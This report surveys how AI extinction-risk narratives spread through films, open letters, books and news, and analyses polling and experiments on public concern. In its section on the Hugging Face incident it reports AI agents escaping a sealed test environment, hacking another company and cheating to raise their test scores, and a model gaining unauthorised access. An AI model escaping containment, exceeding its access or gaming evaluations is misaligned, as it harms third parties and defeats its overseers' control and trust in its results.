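Films brought the story to people long before any open letter did. A single speech in *Terminator 2* (1991) describes an intelligence explosion of sorts, in which the defence system Skynet goes online on August 4, learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware on August 29. The film keeps the sudden jump in ability and the loss of control, but it adds robot soldiers and a hero who can win, and leaves out the research that would make such a jump possible.

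Trippenbach and colleagues credit *Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina* with giving audiences familiar pictures of machines beyond human control, but they think these pictures also make serious warnings sound like blockbuster plots. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, heard similar complaints when they interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars thought the usual stories went to extremes, with AI either solving every problem as if by magic or taking over the world and people's jobs. They mostly blamed the media, science fiction writers and big technology companies, which gain from the attention. Chubb and colleagues did not study films or their audiences directly, so their evidence is what informed people believe the public thinks.

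A film about an existential risk can still change minds. Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success with the public and policymakers. They think it succeeded because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This explanation is plausible, although they proposed it already knowing that the film had succeeded. It also implies that stories about AI would have more effect once AI had caused real harm.

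### The two statements of 2023

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter collected over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories to find out what they had meant by signing. They heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them.

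Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. They worried about misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, job losses and concentration of power, and they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Some also thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious without looking weak.

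*Why They're Worried* was coursework at MIT, and only about a quarter of those contacted replied, so the proportions may not hold for all early signatories. It does show how little a signature count can reveal about what signatories believe. The letter kept Good's concern with control and added a competitive race, a technical threshold and a deadline, but it did not depend on an intelligence explosion. News coverage then focused on a few famous names such as Elon Musk, and people could easily assume that all 50,000 signatories agreed with the whole text.

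The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, avoided this problem in May 2023 by asking people to sign a single 22-word sentence. AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) describes the signatories as hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of top American labs, who wanted the world to take the risk of extinction as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. The sentence included the worst outcome but left out how it might happen, how likely it is and what anyone should do, which made it easy to sign and report. Trippenbach and colleagues consider it the most successful attempt, up to late 2025, to win attention for existential risk. But it gave the people it convinced no specific measure to support. The pause letter did propose one, though few of the signatories interviewed expected it to happen.

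### A scenario and a book

"AI 2027" is a dated, step-by-step story about a fictional company that automates its own research. A group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has since testified to lawmakers, published it in April 2025. It stays much closer to the technical claim than the films do, because the feedback loop drives the plot and the group estimated how much each generation of AI speeds up the work. The group added espionage, a race with China and two alternative endings, in one of which AI kills everyone. Their own median dates were somewhat later than the story's, but people who know only the title would not know that.

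Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI followed in September with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want an international halt. The title refers to superintelligence and extinction but not to an intelligence explosion, because the claim doesn't depend on how fast superintelligence arrives. It also presents extinction as certain, while most worried experts give odds.

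Videos introduced both works to people who would not read them. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, for example, made a roughly half-hour video about "AI 2027". View counts are weak evidence of influence, since a view can last only a few seconds.

The American public radio network NPR handled such material carefully. *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (Kaste, 2025) pointed listeners to a longer discussion of the arguments on both sides and to a reading list. The list includes a short version of the book's argument and a rebuttal, both from *The Atlantic*, along with METR research suggesting that AI might not be speeding up AI development yet. A year later, METR tentatively found the opposite at Anthropic. Listeners who followed the links would have been better informed than those who saw only the book's title. Yet even balanced coverage adds to the total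 amount of coverage and draws attention to the dispute, and both can make a risk seem larger.

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that "AI 2027" attracted media attention for a short time. They doubt that this led to public engagement.

### What people searched for

Search data provide a partial check, because people who look something up are at least curious about it. Trippenbach and colleagues compared search trends up to late 2025 with the main public events. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press reported suicides linked to AI, including that of the teenager Adam Raine.

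Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily people can picture the harm. Any parent can imagine losing a child, and a real case comes to mind more readily than a forecast. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it.

The figures for "AI extinction" would also miss someone who was frightened by the book but searched for its title or asked whether AI will kill us. Search indexes usually show interest relative to a peak, so "near zero" can still mean many people. Even so, searches for "AI regulation" stayed low for more than two years, which is some evidence against the claim that the warnings of 2023 created lasting public demand for rules.

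### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack over a weekend and had reported it to the police. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment. AI agents running on these models escaped from it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that raised their test scores. The immediate consequences were limited.

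The incident did modest damage, but observers took it as a sign of greater danger because they saw it as the first real case of something researchers had predicted for years. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Others called it a "warning shot", which implies that worse will follow. Researchers have since tested messages based on the incident.

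The attack on Hugging Face looked less exceptional inside OpenAI, where an employee told Booth anonymously that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Anthropic had disclosed in April that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access during internal use. The company found out when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. An unexpected email was a smaller story than an attack on another company, and Hugging Face became the standard example.

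Newspapers described the agent as "rogue". The cybersecurity specialist Alan Woodward rejected the word in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) because the agent had done what it was asked, though it cheated to get there. That makes it more like Urban's Turry than Skynet, since it was pursuing a goal without hostility. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor at OpenAI, pointed to an ordinary engineering failure, telling Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants, where Khlaaf has also worked, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

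The incident is good evidence that a leading company can lose control of a model for a time. It isn't evidence of an intelligence explosion on any of these readings, because it doesn't show how fast AI can improve AI. Someone who takes the attack as proof of the whole story overlooks the gap in Good's argument.

The incident also exposed a gap in the law, and it provided a more concrete case for incident reporting than any film or open letter had. Booth notes that California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose this one. Alex Bores, the legislator behind New York's law, said that an earlier version would have required disclosure, but that companies lobbied to weaken it.

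### The warnings of September 2026

In August the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published a detailed account of the attack, but alarm spread more widely only about seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. In the second week of September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10%.

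Researchers had quit over safety before, and few people outside the field noticed. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that by September the Hugging Face incident and AI's mathematical results had made people more receptive to such warnings. The messengers could also reach a large audience. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news of the resignation in an exclusive, Senator Bernie Sanders took it up, and Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out on the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups to help spread the announcement, but thinks nobody expected it to travel so far.

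Lambert wrote this within days, and it is impossible to tell how much each cause contributed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* also starts with the Hugging Face attack, then adds an Anthropic report on attempts to misuse Claude for bioweapons research and the cumulative effect of people using AI and talking about it. In this account, the most immediate cause of the mid-September debate was an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for slower development. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pushed back.

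The story has now reached people who do not follow AI. *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes worry in offices and around dinner tables. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder read the warnings while walking home from her children's school and stopped abruptly in the street.

AI shares also fell, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay the company's stock market launch. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The promise is voluntary, but it is a form of safety governance. It illustrates the 2022 review's point that public reactions can change the risk itself as well as how people see it.

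The September warnings repeated the claims about a feedback loop and loss of control, added a date, a probability and the authority of insiders, and mostly left out the reasons for doubt. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, the national security specialist Connor Martin said that if models become more capable than their designers, people have "by definition" lost control of them. Safety researchers are still trying to find out whether that is true. Lambert objected that people remain a bottleneck in building models and that speakers use "existential risk" to mean quite different things. Chan and colleagues published their account of the frictions on September 28, more than two weeks after the alarm had spread.

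### Whether the attention lasted

Public concern lasted beyond the first week. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll taken on September 18–21. On October 8, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported a September survey in which about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. In mid-November, Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five recent surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them.

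These polls measure opinion, which can stay the same while attention fades. Ranking people's fears comes closer to measuring how prominent an issue is in their minds. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports a Chapman University survey, published on October 20, in which Americans feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than climate change or running short of money. But those effects are very different from extinction, so the September warnings may have had little influence on the ranking.

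News outlets still had something new to report in November, when METR's findings about Anthropic came out. The history of GM food suggests that the fear may fade as coverage declines, while a lower opinion of the technology's benefits persists. Consistently negative polls wouldn't show whether people were still following the story or had stopped weeks ago, but counts of searches and news reports from October onwards would.

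## What opinion surveys show

Polls from autumn 2026 found most Americans uneasy about AI, but unease can mean worry about an outcome or a belief that it is likely. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at only 2% might still worry about it a great deal. Worry and perceived likelihood are both separate from support for specific measures and from salience, which is how important people consider AI relative to other issues.

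### Worry about survival and about misuse

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on September 30 that 73% of US adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The university's polling institute ran the survey with its engineering and business schools. Because the question used the words "could potentially", people could say they were concerned even if they thought the threat was unlikely.

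When the pollsters asked which danger concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, even though the popular story is mostly about machines that escape human control. Most people (53%) also expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected the reverse.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it, and they were optimistic about scientific advances.

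*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that in a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. People can answer "too fast" for very different reasons. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Theusch also brought up *Terminator*, then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A single answer about pace would not distinguish between his worry about work, the film image and his sense that he has no control.

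### How likely people think extinction is

A poll for Politico came closer to measuring likelihood. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online on September 13–15, in the week after the resignation at Anthropic. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The total is 63%, which the article rounds to two-thirds.

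The Argument, an American magazine, got a much lower figure when it surveyed 3,008 voters in late May and early June. About a quarter said extinction from AI was likely. Opinion may not have changed that much over the summer, since someone who puts the chance at one in ten can reasonably call it a moderate risk and also say it is unlikely. The 17% who were almost certain are harder to explain, because present evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. Some may have picked the most dramatic answer without much thought, a common problem in online surveys.

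Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults on April 14, 2023, partly to replicate an earlier YouGov poll. It estimated that 9% of adults thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In the same poll, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Many Americans therefore found the premise of the popular story plausible but did not expect it to lead to extinction within fifty years.

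US adults are less likely than Anthropic's staff to expect fast AI progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, October 2026) compared the two groups using surveys from August. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about the next few years. People who work at an AI company know more about the technology than most, but many probably chose to work there because they expected rapid progress.

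These questions cover extinction, intelligence and scientific discovery, but not whether AI research could speed itself up. They therefore can't show how many people believe in an intelligence explosion.

### Support for rules

People who disagree about the danger often favour the same measures. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The question is better than most because it mentions a drawback, but many respondents saw slower development as a benefit. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A question that mentioned higher prices or the loss of a useful product would be a harder test of support.

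In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked voters to choose between careful AI development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. Opinion was divided on who should be in charge, with 28% naming the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. A majority that supports regulation can easily split once lawmakers have to choose a regulator.

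Republicans and Democrats differ more over how dangerous AI is than over whether to regulate it strictly. In the YouGov poll of September 18–21, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found in August that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. The two polls asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people support regulation without being especially frightened of AI, perhaps because they expect any powerful industry to be regulated.

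### How much the wording matters

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked about federal oversight in eight ways, which makes it unusually useful for seeing how wording affects support. The institute, a think tank that takes part in the debate over AI rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11. Support was highest, at 78%, when the alternative was no regulation. It was lowest, at 59%, for national-security testing of the most capable models, which 23% opposed.

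The institute presents this range as evidence that support holds up when the wording changes, and oversight won every time. But the wording often favoured oversight. The 78% question described standards that would prevent AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative made users responsible for any illegal activity. The eight questions also covered different policies, so some of the 19-point gap reflects people's views on national-security testing rather than the wording.

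Two questions about data centres allow a cleaner comparison because both offered the same ban on a local data centre. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative came with safety, security and worker protections. For many people, the ban was the only way to reject an unregulated data centre.

Stopping AI development depends on the alternative in much the same way:

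| Poll | What people could choose instead | Share choosing to stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Three other options, including slowing down | 30% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Continuing to build more advanced AI | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |

The proposals differ slightly. The institute's ban applied to systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, and Politico's option gave people a reason to agree by describing current AI as "good enough". Even so, a campaigner could honestly quote the last row to show that most voters want a ban, while an opponent could honestly quote the first row to show that few do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organised the pause letter, reported that just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults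 supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. That result is close to the last row, but support might well have been lower if the survey had also offered strict standards as an option.

Surveys tend to find the biggest majorities when they ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. The off-switch question also left out how such a switch would work and what it would cost, and reliable shutdown is an open research problem.

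Offering a "not sure" option affects a poll's headline figure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view in February, almost the same as the 64% AP-NORC found in September. But Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said too quickly. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost no one could have been counted as unsure. The similar figures are therefore not good evidence that opinion stayed the same.

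Something similar probably happened between two polls by the same firm. On May 9–11, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, and the answers added up to 100%. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked a slightly different question, and the share saying "too fast" was lower in every political group. Among independents, it fell from 69% to 59%, and about a fifth gave no opinion, which suggests that the second question let people say they didn't know and the first did not.

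### What the margin of error covers

Sampling error is much smaller than many of these wording effects. For a simple random sample of n people and a result near 50%, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

With the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 voters, this gives about 3.1 percentage points. The institute reports 4.2, which is larger because its sample was not a simple random one. The square of the ratio is the design effect, the factor by which a survey's design increases the variance of its results:

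(4.2 ÷ 3.1)² ≈ 1.8

Weighting usually accounts for much of this loss of precision. If a panel contains too few young men, for example, pollsters give each young man's answers extra weight, so the result depends more on a few people. With a design effect of 1.8, the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 550 voters.

A design effect near 1.8 is ordinary. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) published a design effect of 1.68 and a margin of 3.5 points for a survey of 1,330 adults, and the same formula gives that margin. Politico reported a margin of only 2.2 points for its poll, which is what simple random sampling would give for 2,064 people. CBS News (2026) also interviewed 2,064 adults, in May, and reported a margin of 2.7 points. Politico's margin is probably smaller because the pollsters left out the effect of weighting, not because their poll was more precise.

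The margin also assumes that weighting has made the sample representative. The AI Policy Institute recruited people from online panels that anyone can volunteer to join, and volunteers may differ from other voters in ways that age, education and past votes don't capture. The institute says that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers. The similar answers are reassuring about the institute's methods, but less reassuring about volunteer panels in general, because YouGov also uses one.

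Polls disagree about which age groups worry most about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The results may differ because the polls asked different questions of different populations. Each could be accurate for the question it asked, so one survey is not enough to establish which generation fears AI most.

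### Agreement without priority

Seismic, a non-profit that wants the public to engage with the risks of AI, surveyed people in five countries in June 2025 and found that AI ranked low among the problems they cared about. Large majorities can still support AI rules because most survey questions don't make people choose between issues. Eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that human control of AI should be a government priority, but they did not have to rank it against other issues. Almost as many gave high importance to protecting workers, and most did so for the environment and the economy.

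Little had changed by mid-2026, when The Argument's poll found that 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, although about a quarter thought extinction from AI was likely. Even if that 6% all came from the group who thought extinction likely, about three-quarters of the group would have left AI out of their top two. Perhaps they think extinction is far away, or that no politician can prevent it. Some may have agreed with an alarming statement that has little effect on how they live or vote.

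The poll came before both the Hugging Face incident and the September warnings, so it can't show whether those moved AI up the list. The Chapman University survey published in October suggests that AI had become prominent among Americans' fears, but people can fear AI without making it a voting priority. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but someone can expect that without planning to vote any differently.

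Voters can quickly come to care more about an issue once its danger becomes concrete. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing The Argument's poll, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter to voters. The magazine's head of political data compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did it. If AI follows the same course, today's low ranking is a poor guide to how voters would react to a disaster, but it does matter for rules that governments would have to adopt beforehand.

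### Trends since 2018

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports one of the earliest detailed surveys, of 2,000 US adults in June 2018. After reading a short explanation of AI, 41% supported developing it and 22% opposed it, while 82% thought robots or AI needed careful management. Asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical person, 12% expected an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction. A large majority therefore supported careful management before ChatGPT, the 2023 letters and the 2026 warnings.

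The most useful series on extinction comes from YouGov, which asks how concerned people are, if at all, that AI might wipe out humanity. On April 3, 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, the figure was 43% of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% of 1,110 adults for nearly the same wording in late 2024. By June 2025, according to YouGov, the figure was back at 43%. Concern thus fell slightly overall during two years that included the extinction statement, the Bletchley Park summit and the publication of "AI 2027".

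More recently, opinion has split along political lines in a way the overall averages don't show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported in September 2026 that concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, but had gone from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Rutgers found a similar split in confidence that AI would act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure barely moved.

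Other repeated questions cover AI in general. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited had risen two points since an earlier poll, but this could easily be chance, since the margin of error for one poll alone was 1.8 points. In March 2025, YouGov (2025) let people choose several words for their feelings about advances in AI, and YouGov (2026) repeated the question a year later. The share who chose "concerned" was the same both times, as was the share who chose "cautious".

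Answers to questions about practical effects changed much more. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share of Quinnipiac respondents who expect AI to do harm in their daily lives rose 11 points within a year. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found an even larger increase in the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Research!America (2026), a medical research advocacy group, has asked since 2020 whether AI has tremendous potential or presents significant risks "such as job loss, loss of privacy, or data abuse".

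| What people said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
| "Concerned" about advances in AI (YouGov) | 47%, March 2025 | 47%, April 2026 |
| More harm than good in daily life (Bloomberg Law) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
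| Significant risks, not tremendous potential (Research!America) | About 33%, 2020 | 49%, 2026 |

General unease about AI was already high and stayed about the same, while more people came to expect AI to affect them personally. Stories about extinction probably don't explain the rise in worry about jobs. News of layoffs, company announcements and people's own experience of AI at work are more plausible explanations, although none of these polls tested the causes.

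### Britain

YouGov has tracked extinction fears in Britain since 2016, when it asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction and 5% chose robots or AI. YouGov (2023) reported a sudden ten-point rise in 2023. But during the Bletchley Park summit that November, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that 18% of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought of everyday matters such as jobs and society. These figures had hardly changed since YouGov last asked, despite front-page coverage of the end of humanity.

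People again express far more worry when asked directly. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of 1,287 British adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Economic worry is about as common. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported in May that seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest.

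The 75% is close to the 73% that Quinnipiac found in the United States nine months later, after the September warnings. The countries and the exact questions differ, but the similarity suggests that about three-quarters of people may say they are concerned whenever a pollster asks whether AI *could* threaten humanity, with or without a recent scare.

### Why a rise after a news story may have another cause

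After the September warnings, YouGov published an article titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* and introduced it by mentioning that week's warnings, so readers will naturally connect the two. To show that a story raised concern, though, a pollster would need at least results for the same question from shortly before the story, and would then have to rule out other events in between as the cause.

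Pollsters often have no measurement from before the event. YouGov's American series on extinction begins 12 days after the pause letter of March 2023, so it can't show what people thought before the letter. Quinnipiac's question about survival likewise has no result from before the September warnings. Quinnipiac did repeat its question on harm in daily life, and the figure was 55% in March and 53% after the warnings. In March, it also found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general. Much of the concern that people attribute to September already existed in the spring.

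The British series has earlier readings, but it fails the second condition. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the time of the 2023 poll many people had tried it or heard others talk about it. They may have become more afraid because the software impressed them, because they read the experts' warnings, or because the two together made the danger believable. The possible causes are even harder to separate in September 2026, when the resignation at Anthropic, the calls for a slowdown by company leaders, AI's successes in mathematics and the campaign disputes over data centres all came close together.

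Politics is another possible explanation. Liberals and conservatives could hear the same warnings, but only liberals became more worried over the period YouGov covered. Liberals may have heard the warnings more often or trusted the speakers more. They may also have reacted to President Trump, who has dismissed the existential risk and promoted AI as a national priority. The Rutgers figures partly support the political explanation, because before the September warnings Democrats had already lost confidence in AI and Republicans had gained it.

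Public anxiety can also increase coverage of AI. Editors publish more about AI when readers are anxious, and anxious people are more likely to click. If a survey finds more worry among people who have read about the intelligence explosion, the reason may be that people who were already worried sought out the stories. Pollsters also follow the news, and a sudden run of surveys about extinction can make a fear look new when pollsters just hadn't asked about it recently.

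Surveys would provide better evidence if they asked the same people the same questions before and after a story appeared, and recorded who had come across it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a nationally representative panel its core questions on AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, so it already has two measurements from before the September alarm. A third round would show whether opinion changed more after September than it had between spring and summer. Isolating the story's effect would still require a randomised experiment.

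## Whether the story raises concern or distracts from present harms

Most experiments of this kind test whether warnings make people think worse of AI or worry more about it. The largest set of experiments also tests the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to harms AI causes now, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and lost jobs. If the hypothesis is true, a story could make people take superintelligence seriously but also make them less willing to deal with existing problems.

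### Limited worry and limited attention

The story could distract people from present harms by making them worry less about those harms. Psychologists call this idea the "finite pool of worry". People have limited emotional resources, so when they become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. The story could also distract institutions, which have limited time, staff and money. A parliament can hold only so many hours of hearings, a regulator may have only a few staff who understand AI, and a foundation has a limited budget. Hearings on superintelligence take up time that could be spent on facial recognition, even if everyone in the room stays equally worried about both.

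During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers compared people's worry about climate change with their attention to it. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of four measures of how serious they considered climate change showed no significant change, and the fourth fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half once the pandemic began. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also found that as attention to COVID-19 rose across the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not.

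However, Evensen and colleagues cite studies in which the 2008 recession did reduce concern about climate change, and the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed. Still, the pandemic results suggest that attention is more limited than worry, so distraction is more plausible in institutions than in individuals. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a virus and climate change are separate problems, while extinction and biased algorithms both involve AI. A scare about one might make people look harder at the other.

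### The *Nature* editorial and a reply

The best-known complaint about distraction is *Nature*'s June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, published a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction. It argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that this portrayal lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and excludes other communities. The editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

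Others made similar arguments that year. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in *Scientific American* that companies' research reports misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in *Noema*, suggested that this might happen because people have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole debate can turn towards one subject at once.

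In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) accused *Nature* of forgetting a basic rule of risk management: the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual chance at about 1 in 100.

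Price thinks the acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. Even at those odds, a disaster that would kill eight billion people means 800 deaths on average. By this standard, people who want to set the danger aside must be almost certain they are right, while people who want to study it need only show that it isn't negligible. One objection is that a big enough imaginary disaster would then justify forbidding almost anything. Price considers the objection reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that worried experts give are far from tiny.

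This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the risk, but even if Price is right that the danger deserves study, *Nature* could be right that talk of doom crowds out other subjects. Price argues that good regulation has to deal with short-term and long-term risks together, and that specialising in one would waste resources. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) similarly argues that audits and safety standards can address both. That is plausible for audits, which can check a system for both bias and dangerous abilities, but a law on deepfakes or a limit on the size of training runs would each mainly address one kind of risk.

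### The Zurich experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether these narratives draw people's attention away from present harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran the experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

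Each experiment randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. The second read five about AI's present harms, the third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the writing quality the same across topics.

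Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits in up to three ways:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The February experiment measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about each separately in May and used all three measures in June. The table shows the difference between people who read the existential-risk headlines and the control group.

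| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
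| Capability to cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
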